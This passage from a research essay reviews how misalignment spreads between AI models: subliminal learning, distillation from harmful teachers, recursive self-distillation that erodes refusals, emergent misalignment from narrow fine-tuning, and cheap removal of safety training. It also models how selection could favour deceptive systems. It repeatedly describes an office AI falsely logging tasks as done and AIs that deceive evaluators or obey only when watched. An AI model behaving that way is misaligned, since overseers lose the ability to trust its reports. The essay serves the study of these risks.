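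*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found something similar in real models. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, and the student learns a shift in nearly the same direction because this helps it reproduce the numbers. When the researchers removed that direction from the training data, the trait did not pass on.

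Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. It grew and then shrank as they raised the adapter's rank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context, such as the short opening text that normally gives Qwen its name and maker. One student, trained with this text on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the text and 12.9 per cent without it. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

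If Nief and colleagues are right, a small firm that uses LoRA to save money faces more danger than a large company that trains all of a model's weights. Small firms are also the most likely to pick a student and a teacher from the same popular family of open models.

Testing the student for the teacher's known traits may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well, sometimes more strongly than the original.

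A developer can usually prevent the transfer by choosing a student from a different family than the teacher. Nief and colleagues also describe earlier work that eliminated it by skipping, during training, the tokens that teacher and student would predict differently. Skipping them makes ordinary distillation less effective, because they are often the tokens the student can learn from. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits after training from the student's adapter, without access to the training data.

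### A teacher that only scores the student's text

The students in these experiments trained on text that the teacher wrote. In May 2026, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reported in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that harmful behaviour can pass to a student even when the student writes all of the text itself.

Researchers made each teacher model by fine-tuning a safe model on harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as requests for medical advice. The student model started from the same safe model and trained only on harmless requests. When the teacher wrote the answers, another AI model removed any harmful ones before the student trained on them.

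In *on-policy distillation*, the student answers a request, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in the answer. Training then makes the student favour tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.4, the student becomes more likely to use that token in similar places.

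The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. An AI judge counted an answer as harmful only if it was also coherent.

| Model | Who wrote the training text | What the teacher supplied | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe model | – | – | 6.7% |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher | The text | 57.6% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | Student | Its probability for each token the student chose | 67.2% |
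| Student, off-policy distillation | Teacher | The text, and its probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% |
| Teacher | – | – | 83.3% |

Askin and colleagues removed the student's harmful answers before they could affect its weights, and the student ended up just as misaligned. They were testing whether the misalignment arose because the student occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher's scores reinforced it. The filter discarded 15 to 20 per cent of the answers.

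The subject of the training text strongly affected how much of the teacher's behaviour the student picked up. When the training requests were mathematics problems, the student gave harmful answers only 24.5 per cent of the time after on-policy distillation, although it had trained on six times as many examples. The kinds of request on which the student misbehaved depended mainly on the teacher.

Askin and colleagues' results show that the effect is not limited to number sequences. Because they used LoRA adapters and gave student and teacher the same starting weights, the results don't show whether it also occurs with full training or between model families. Nief and colleagues had found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, the model in which Askin and colleagues found strong transfer of harmful behaviour. Everyday requests on many subjects may simply give a teacher more opportunity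 to influence a student than strings of digits do.

For a developer, the practical consequence is that checking the training text is not enough. The teacher has to be sound as well.

Good behaviour also passed from teacher to student. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a safe teacher, all three methods reduced harmful answers to nearly the original model's level. Students trained by harmful teachers never became quite as harmful as their teachers. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. Among closely related models, a sound design may therefore be easier to pass on than a flawed one, if someone has a sound teacher and a reason to use it.

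### Text by and about earlier models

AI companies also train new models on material from their own earlier ones. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes four kinds of inertia that could carry present behaviour into future models. *Direct inertia* works through training data, without anyone choosing to preserve the behaviour. *Institutional inertia* comes from the difficulty of changing a company's rules and methods. *User-and-developer inertia* comes from people's habits and from software that relies on existing behaviour. *Norm-setting inertia* comes from public expectations.

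Direct inertia can begin with a routine way of making training data. A company gives its current model problems with checkable answers, keeps the attempts that succeed and uses them to train the next model. Forethought argues that these attempts could pass on values as well as skill, even though the company selects them for being correct. It notes that in some experiments, a teacher model's intentions reached the student model even after researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them.

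Correct answers also reflect the methods of the model that wrote them. If the old model's successful solutions all skip a final check, the new model may learn to skip it too, even on problems where the check matters. Forethought connects this with the *persona selection model*, a theory that training a model to give certain answers teaches it to be the sort of character that would give them. If so, a new model trained on a vast number of its predecessor's answers should come to resemble the predecessor well beyond the subjects of those answers.

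What people write about earlier models can also influence later ones. In experiments, models trained on discussions of misbehaving AI tended to misbehave in the ways described, and post-training removed most but not all of this effect. Forethought suspects that text about a named assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, could affect its successors in the same way. Any company that trains on web pages could pick up traits this way, even without access to the earlier model or its weights. However, such text probably passes on little detail, and only traits that people have noticed and written about.

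Forethought concedes that direct inertia is probably easy to overcome for narrow, easily noticed behaviours, because a company can create training examples that counteract them. Broad attitudes and goals may be much harder to change quickly. The false "done" entries in the office scenario are narrow but hard to notice. Once engineers had identified them, they could probably train them away, so the delay in noticing them matters more than how strongly later systems inherit them.

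### Recipes, written rules and habits

A training recipe can reproduce a flaw in a model with entirely new weights. If a company rewards its models for tasks logged as complete without checking that the work was done, each new model may independently learn to make false entries. The company can stop this by changing the recipe, but only after someone traces the flaw to the reward.

Companies also reuse the documents that set out how their models should behave, though they describe them as provisional. OpenAI writes its *Model Spec* to cover no more than about the next three months, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to the constitution for its Claude models.

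Forethought nevertheless expects the changes to be small, for four reasons. A major revision needs new agreement among lawyers, engineers, managers and others. The company may have adapted its training methods to the existing document. Billions of conversations have exposed many of the current rules' weaknesses, while new rules would bring unknown ones. And the people who wrote the document may be attached to it. Forethought considers these reasons plausible but has not measured how strong they are.

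They would matter most if AI began to improve very quickly. Forethought imagines a model whose intelligence doubles every week for two or three months as each generation designs the next. The people in charge would have many urgent decisions to make, and keeping the previous model's rules would seem the safe choice. AI could help rewrite the rules, but it may be better at research with clear measures of success than at judging which rules are good. If people suspected the AI was misaligned, they would also have good reason not to let it write its successor's rules.

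Users' habits can preserve a model's behaviour even when its developer wants to change it. OpenAI had difficulty withdrawing GPT-4o because many users were attached to its manner. Software that depends on a model can be harder to change than users' tastes. A firm whose product relies on a model to refuse dangerous requests may have no filter of its own, and would have to build one before switching to a model that refused less. A rival developer that wants this firm's business has a reason to imitate the first model's refusals, so behaviour can spread between companies that share neither weights nor data. Forethought points out that these pressures affect only existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not have begun.

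Public expectations also make a trait harder to change. If several companies' models were known to treat politicians impartially, a government that demanded a model loyal to itself would be visibly breaking that standard, and voters or customers might object. Forethought thinks such norms would protect good behaviour more than bad. They could hardly protect a flaw that nobody had noticed, so such a flaw would have to persist through weights, training data or recipes.

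## How a small change can make a safe design unsafe

A flaw can enter a lineage in three ways. The original system may already have it, someone may introduce it on purpose, or a change that looks harmless may cause it.

Most original systems have some flaws. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models before altering them. On questions meant to reveal deception, AI judges counted 46 to 70 per cent of the answers as deceptive, depending on the model.

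A model can also have a flaw that doesn't show until the model is changed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied *features* in four open-weight models. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable theme, such as sarcasm or manipulation. Amplifying a single feature in a safe model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A later change may therefore only bring out something the original model learned from its pretraining data.

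According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), someone can deliberately remove a model's safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. A company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can detect this and withdraw the altered model, but nobody can do so for open weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) draws on a census of about 2,700 derivatives of four small open models. The derivatives include ordinary coding models as well as models whose makers had removed the refusals or trained on harmful data.

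In the opening scenario, a harmless-looking change caused the office system to make false entries. Premise 3 matters most for changes like this, because nobody has a reason to look for the damage.

### What counts as a small change

A change can be small because it takes few examples, little money or a short training run, or because it makes little visible difference to ordinary behaviour. A change is often small in only one of these ways. When Domingues and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B for a single pass on various narrow sets of examples, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. The training was cheap, but customers would notice the drop. A company could also spend millions retraining a model to run on different hardware, and customers might notice no difference.

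The most worrying changes are easy to make and hard to notice. More people can make an easy change than a difficult one, so flaws arise more often, and they last longer when the change that caused them goes unnoticed.

A third measure is how far the weights move, but even a short move can do damage if it is in the wrong direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that a model's safe behaviour depends on a small number of the directions in which its weights can change. Training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, at first moves the weights in other directions and seems harmless, but the path then curves towards the sensitive ones. In this analysis, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it is 1 unit after 100 steps, it would be about 16 units after 200 and 81 after 300. A developer who checked safety after a short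 trial run could therefore be falsely reassured.

### Why a near miss might be worse

*The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, an essay that was online by May 2012, argues that designs close to a friendly AI (FAI) can be more dangerous than designs far from it. In one example, an AI that truly loves humanity concludes, through reasoning too long for anyone to check, that people should be put down like a sick old dog. It then releases a virus that keeps everyone blissfully happy until they die. In another, an AI cuts each person's brain in two because the halves want slightly different things.

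These AIs do terrible things to people because their goals are about people. An AI with an unrelated goal might have less reason to involve them. The more capable an AI is, the more a small error in its goal matters. Suppose people value ten things and a designer includes only nine. A weak system that pursues the nine will do mostly good, but a system that can move resources freely will take everything from the tenth, which might be freedom or honesty, if that adds even slightly to the others.

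The essay also argues from geometry. A ball that just fits inside a cube fills 52 per cent of it in three dimensions, but only 0.25 per cent in ten. Likewise, if a design has ten properties, nearly every version that is within tolerance on each property separately could still be too far off overall.

One reader summarized the argument in three steps. First, nearly friendly AIs can be much worse than AIs that simply kill everyone. Second, mistakes in code, concepts or last-minute decisions make it almost certain that a project will miss its target. Third, it is therefore not obvious that aiming for friendliness helps. Someone replied that people are too unreliable to get that close to friendliness, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills them. They suggested claiming only that if someone does build a nearly friendly AI, the result is likely to be monstrous.

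The conditional version fits the copying scenario better than it fitted the AI projects of 2012, because anyone who alters a safe system starts close to a safe design. The comparison with distant designs is much weaker. The essay argues that an AI built without any attempt at friendliness might spare people, because humans evolved without any such attempt and yet now make some sacrifices to protect endangered species. This is a single example, and many of those species are endangered because of humans. The argument also assumes an AI that pursues one goal very competently, whereas the office system's fault is more like a bad habit that does limited damage each time.

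### Whether a nearly right design would correct itself

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues the opposite, that an AI with goals close enough to the right ones would move closer to them. A *basin of attraction* is a set of starting points from which a process leads to the same end, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs down to the same river. The standard example is *value learning*, in which an AI treats its idea of what people want as a guess and improves it as evidence comes in. The essay extends the claim to any sufficiently capable AI with nearly the right goals, because such an AI could work out that it needed to learn people's values.

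It sets three conditions.

1. The AI must be willing to change its goals, and must stay willing until they are right. It cannot use its current goals to judge whether to replace them, since by that standard the answer is always no.
2. Whoever makes the changes, the AI or its developers, must direct them towards what people want. The AI has to care about this as well as understand it, so it must be roughly aligned from the start.
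3. The changes must bring net progress without ever taking the AI outside the basin. This is a hard research problem, and the AI and people working together must be capable of solving it.

The essay tries to satisfy the first two conditions by arguing that a tool's purpose comes from its maker, so an AI that understood itself as something made would regard an error in its goals as a defect to repair. The essay concedes that an AI trained on human writing may instead think like a human and put its own interests first.

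The near-miss argument and the basin argument can both be right. Suppose each round of revision turns an error of *e* into *e*²/10. An error of 8 shrinks to 6.4, then 4.1, then 1.7, and soon almost vanishes. An error of 11 grows to 12.1, then 14.6, then 21.4. The two designs start only 3 units apart but end up far apart because the edge of the basin, at 10, lies between them. A small change is dangerous if it crosses that edge or damages the correction process itself. Yudkowsky called damage to the correction process a catastrophic failure of friendliness.

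Current models only partly meet the conditions. A model such as the office system does not revise its own weights while it works, so correcting an error depends on its developers noticing it and changing the weights. Some developers let a model train on its own outputs, but that process has no built-in tendency to make the model safer.

### A model that trains on its own answers

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a kind of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra text, such as feedback or an instruction, and the student learns to give the same answers without it. Developers use this method to improve models' abilities.

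In the main experiment, the extra text, or cue, was the word "Excellent". The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the original model had refused or answered safely. Each update had four steps.

1. The model receives a request together with the cue and writes an answer.
2. The researchers remove the cue and calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answer without it.
3. They adjust the weights slightly to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.
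4. The altered model becomes both teacher and student for the next request.

The quantity that training reduces, called the *loss*, adds up the differences over all the tokens in the answer:

loss = Σₜ KL( *p*(token *t* | request, cue, earlier tokens) ‖ *p*(token *t* | request, earlier tokens) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. During each update, the model's probabilities with the cue stay fixed, so its probabilities without the cue move towards them.

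The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, none of which were used in training. Qwen3 14B complied with 31 per cent of them before training and 97 per cent after six passes through the 20 training requests, or 120 updates. For Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Both models did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions about format and length, so a developer who tested only these abilities would not have noticed the change.

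Adding the cue to harmful requests did not by itself make the original models comply more often. The phrase "I like Owls" had a similar effect to "Excellent", raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89 per cent, but "Do not help with my request" did not make the models less safe. In a more realistic version, a simulated user gave friendly feedback on each answer and praised the model's refusals, yet Qwen's compliance rose to as much as 55 per cent. It rose to as much as 64 per cent when the user instead stated a preference for clear, accessible explanations before the model answered.

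The loop seems to be responsible. Compliance did not rise when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original safe answers in the ordinary way, or when they kept the original model as the teacher throughout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer and that each round builds on the last. If each update raised the odds of some opening phrase by 3 per cent, 120 updates would multiply those odds by about 35. With a fixed teacher, the increase could not exceed 3 per cent.

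Some, but not all, harmless requests could also have this effect. The table shows how often the models complied with SORRY-Bench requests after training with the cue "Excellent".

| Training requests | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Specially selected harmless | 83% | 70% |

Random harmless requests alone did not cause misalignment. The researchers found harmless requests that did by using a model they had already misaligned. They calculated which requests would push the weights towards the misaligned model's answers, and repeated the search as training went on. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident. A mixture that includes some harmful requests is more plausible, since users send them and developers use them in safety training, but the smallest share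 of harmful requests tested in a mixture was a quarter.

The highest figures also overstate the danger somewhat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each model's results from the stage of training when it was most compliant but still coherent. With longer training, the models eventually produced nonsense. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores how harmful each answer is, the models trained on selected harmless requests reached only 24 and 21 per cent. The experiments covered two model families, with models of up to 32 billion weights, but larger models in the Qwen family changed more, so the results give no reason to expect that size protects a model.

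### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that results from training on one narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. As Domingues and colleagues recount, the altered model also gave harmful answers on topics unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and endorsed eradicating humanity.

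*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore depends on both the faulty code and what the examples imply about why the assistant is writing it.

Betley's result did not show how common the effect is across models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 sets of narrow examples that can cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the subject of the training. They measured each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

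shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved 20 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.2 for four of the others. It was 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. These two were the newest models, which is encouraging, but Qwen's shift may be small because the adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points of general ability, so part of its score may reflect poorer answers rather than a greater tendency to misbehave.

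The usual test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions, and Domingues and colleagues found that it can miss real changes in behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on it, although their discriminatory behaviour had shifted by 0.18. Models trained on wrong mathematics also scored zero, although their deception had shifted by 0.31.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect also occurs when models learn from rewards instead of examples. The paper's 2025 version traced the effect to a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. The pretraining texts that activated this feature most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. On this account, narrow training makes the model play a character it learned in pretraining.

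Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared the original model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training examples. The closer the two were, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the training examples as code instead of advice, or the reverse, while keeping the same content, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

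Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage is uneven and that the original model's internal activity partly predicts it. A careful developer could use that activity to work out, before training, which questions would most need testing afterwards.

The effect also depends on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to make it safe again with only 40 good examples. The good answers happened to be longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Emergent misalignment is real, since several groups have reproduced it, but a rate measured on one model with one set of examples is weak evidence of the rate for another model or set.

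### Side effects of training models to reason

Developers often train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and programming. This is usually a substantial change with obvious benefits. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined the side effects by comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from.

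The study covered three methods: fine-tuning a model on worked solutions, rewarding it for good reasoning, and distilling a stronger reasoning model into it. The table gives averages for answers to neutral instructions.

| | Before reasoning training | Worked solutions | Rewards | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
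| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to make a moral judgement | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Each method did harm in at least one respect, but the harms differed. Training on worked solutions had the worst effect on toxicity, and training with rewards had the worst effect on stereotyping. Distillation made models better at protecting private information. When the researchers supplied three examples that encouraged leaks, the leak rate after distillation was 49.7 per cent, down from 96.5 per cent.

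A model that refuses four out of five simple moral questions would annoy its users and probably never become popular. An increase in stereotyping is harder to notice, particularly if the developer reports only mathematics scores. In the researchers' main comparison, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 49.8 to 70.8 per cent, while safety fell from 80 to 20 per cent. However, the figures for different measures come from different training methods, so the comparison does not describe a single model that got worse in every way.

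Kini and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far each kind of training moved a model from its starting point. On moral questions, a small model moved about 19 units after training with rewards and 410 after training on worked solutions. Training on worked solutions also did more harm to moral judgement. The measure could serve as a warning sign, but an imprecise one, because on the toxicity questions distillation moved the model slightly further than rewards did, yet distilled models were less toxic on average. The study covered models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the leading systems.

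### How often harmless changes do harm

In many of these experiments, researchers chose examples they expected to cause trouble. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning give a better idea of how common the damage is, but their results vary widely.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that training all of a model's weights on just 100 harmless examples undid much of its safety training. Even with examples chosen to conflict least with safety, more than 52 per cent of harmful requests succeeded in every condition.

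By contrast, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found little average change in safety across 235 variants of four models. All the variants were trained on harmless conversations, using methods that change few or none of the original weights. Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. LoRA adapters tended to preserve safety or improve it slightly, while methods that train an artificial prompt tended to reduce it. Of the four models, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average.

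The choice of method matters because most published adapters use the same one, LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues found 49,982 adapters on Hugging Face, of which 48,007 (96 per cent) used LoRA.

However, LoRA does not guarantee safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used it to train six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. Counting repeated runs and other settings, they tested 357 models. Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests after training. Qwen3-0.6B usually complied with fewer, perhaps because its answers had become worse in general. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in languages other than English generally made the same model comply with fewer harmful requests in English,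 so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

For 12 of their 13 sets of harmful examples, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same questions. These models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the content of the examples matters more than further training itself, at least with adapters and a mild training setting.

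Most seemingly harmless changes seem to leave safety roughly unchanged or shift it slightly in either direction, but a minority do serious damage. The size of that minority is unknown because nobody has tested a random sample of the variants people use. The studies of ordinary fine-tuning also mainly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which does damage only if someone makes such a request. A fault like the office system's false entries could affect every customer, and a test of refusals would not reveal it.

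Even if only a small minority of harmless-looking changes do serious damage, one of them could make a widely used model unsafe. Suppose developers make one such change to each of 200 widely used models. If one change in a thousand does serious damage, the chance that at least one model becomes unsafe is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. If one change in a hundred does, the chance is about 87 per cent. Whether the damage then spreads depends on how many developers build on the unsafe model.

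## How selection among descendants can favour a flaw

Developers choose which model to build on by comparing what they can see, such as price, speed, test scores and the number of jobs a model finishes. If a flaw improves one of these, or comes with something else that does, developers will copy the flawed variant more often than its rivals, even though nobody wants the flaw.

The office system in the opening scenario has both kinds of advantage. Customers like its independence, and its false "done" entries lead anyone who counts completed jobs to think it is more reliable than it is.

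### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a flawed variant makes up 1 per cent of the systems in use, and in each generation developers copy it 1.2 times as often as the others. A generation here is one round in which people replace their systems or build new ones. The odds that a randomly chosen system has the flaw start at 1 to 99 and multiply by 1.2 each time:

odds after *n* generations = (1/99) × 1.2^*n*

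The variant makes up half of all systems after about 25 generations, or after about 7 if developers copy it twice as often as the others.

| Generations | Share if copied 1.2 times as often | Share if copied twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 6% | 91% |
| 25 | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 94% | over 99.9% |

Biologists use the same arithmetic, which they call *replicator dynamics*, for the spread of genes. How much it matters for AI depends on how many generations a lineage lasts. The Granite 3.1 family tree had five, and only a few trees on Hugging Face reached nearly 40. Over five generations, a slight advantage has little effect, but a twofold advantage takes a rare variant to a quarter of the market.

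A flaw can spread without making a system more popular. Suppose developers copy the office system 25 per cent more often because customers dislike approval requests, but 4 per cent less often because its false entries annoy a few customers. They still copy it 1.2 times as often as older systems (1.25 × 0.96). If a competitor then offers the same convenience without the false entries, developers copy the competitor's system only about 4 per cent more often per generation. Starting with 1 per cent of the market for such systems, it would need about 113 generations to reach half.

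Repairs work against selection. The *Price equation*, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, separates the two effects:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E[*w* Δ*z*]/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is how much each system gets copied, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the change in the trait between a system and its copies. The first term, a covariance, is positive if systems with more of the trait get copied more, whatever the reason. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that the equation is a form of accounting and does not by itself predict anything.

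If 10 per cent of systems have the flaw and developers copy them 1.2 times as often as the others, selection raises the share to 11.8 per cent in one generation. If developers happen to remove the flaw from one in ten of the flawed copies, the share is 10.6 per cent instead. Over many generations, it settles at 40 per cent. To eliminate the flaw, developers would have to remove it from more than one in six of the flawed copies.

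### Natural selection or domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the stronger claim that selection will tend to make advanced AI systems selfish, meaning that they preserve themselves, gather resources and seek dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out and criticise his argument.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy some of their features. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Animals evolve to help others only in special circumstances, such as when the others are relatives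 or can return the favour. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to arise for AIs that are better than people at every kind of thinking. AI generations could also be far shorter than biological ones, so complex adaptations could develop quickly.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, variations are mostly small, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody plans the outcome. AI developers make large changes on purpose, can partly predict the results, and borrow ideas from rival systems. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders select animals for traits such as docility. Companies could likewise select AIs for obedience, and fierce competition between companies would not turn this into blind selection. Boudry and Friederich do agree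 with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which they think could gravely endanger human societies.

The domestication reply answers the prediction of selfishness well, as long as people do the choosing. It is less reassuring about flaws in general. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, a problem the breeders could hear. People who want obedient AIs can select only for the obedience they can observe, so they may end up choosing systems that obey mainly when someone is checking.

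### Harris's tree of possible programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London models AIs that design their own successors while people still decide which ones to run. Harris adapted the model from the mathematics of biological evolution.

The model begins with one program. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and no program ever appears twice, so the possibilities form an endless branching tree. A program's *fitness* is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. They might base it on scores in a set of tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to the system. The amount of program *n* in the next generation is

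*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

where *y*ₘ is the current amount of program *m*, *f*ₘ is its fitness and *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that the successor it designs is *n*. People control *f* but not *Q*.

A *trait* is any property that a program either has or lacks, and it is *heritable* if every successor of a program with the trait also has it. Descent from a particular program is always heritable. A flaw is heritable in this strict sense only if no successor loses it.

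A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its descendants, taken together, multiply per generation:

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞

*Z*ₙ(*s*) is the total amount of program *n*'s descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit of *n*. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After two, they are equal, and after ten, B's is 256 times as large as A's. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

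Harris proves that a descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's success also counts towards the ancestor's. A lineage whose exponent falls below the original program's may do well for a while, but its share eventually shrinks to almost nothing. If every exponent exists and each generation has one program with the highest exponent, all programs in the distant future will descend from that program. Under these conditions premise 2 follows mathematically, but the common ancestor need not be the most popular or capable system of its own generation.

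### Locked copies and rising fitness

If every program makes only exact copies of itself, selection raises mean fitness each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. For example, if half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises to 2.5 in the next generation.

Fitness does not always rise when successors differ from their parents. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs only one possible successor, so selection has no alternatives to act on. If each successor is less fit than its parent, fitness can fall to zero.

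Biological evolution can also favour a less fit but more robust type, an effect called *survival of the flattest*. Suppose one type has a fitness of 2 but half its variants fail, while another has a fitness of 1.5 and only a tenth of its variants fail. The first population stays the same size, while the second grows by 35% each generation. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Harris doesn't expect the biological model to apply to AIs that redesign themselves radically, but fine-tuning usually makes smaller changes. Selection among fine-tuned models might therefore favour designs that still work well after small changes, at least in ways that customers notice.

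Harris examines two conditions that limit the decline. Under *η-preservation*, every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. The long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness then cannot fall below η times the highest fitness any program can reach. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 10, the lower bound on the mean is only 1, and fitness itself may keep fluctuating above and below that value.

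The stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a *locked copy*, which has the same fitness and can only copy itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest reachable value and almost every program ends up close to it.

Suppose that value is 10 and η is 0.1. A program with a fitness close to 10 puts at least a tenth of its offspring into a reserve of locked copies with a fitness above 9.5. This reserve then multiplies by nearly 10 each generation, while the program has at most 9 unlocked offspring. Programs outside the reserve therefore multiply by no more than 9.5 on average, so the reserve eventually takes over.

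The argument fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, and most of its own successors may be useless. This can happen repeatedly, so low-fitness programs may remain a large share of the population.

Released weights are a real example of a nearly locked copy, since people can run them unchanged for as long as they like. Locking a system preserves the traits that attracted computing resources, including any flaw that helped attract them.

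### When deception adds to fitness

Fitness in Harris's model measures how many resources a program attracts, which may differ from its usefulness to people. With locking and limited fitness, expected usefulness approaches the level at the highest fitness, if average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits. That level could be low. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, even a tiny remaining share of such programs could outweigh the good done by all the others.

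Harris then splits fitness into two parts:

*f* = *f*ᵤ (from real usefulness) + *f*_d (from deception or other influence on the evaluator)

Suppose usefulness can add up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. Under locking, average fitness approaches 10, which requires the maximum of both. An honest program with a usefulness of 8 therefore loses to an equally useful one that also deceives its evaluators. The ratio of the deceptive program's share to the honest one's multiplies by 10/8, or 1.25, each generation, so the deceptive program would grow from 1 per cent of their combined total to half in about 21 generations.

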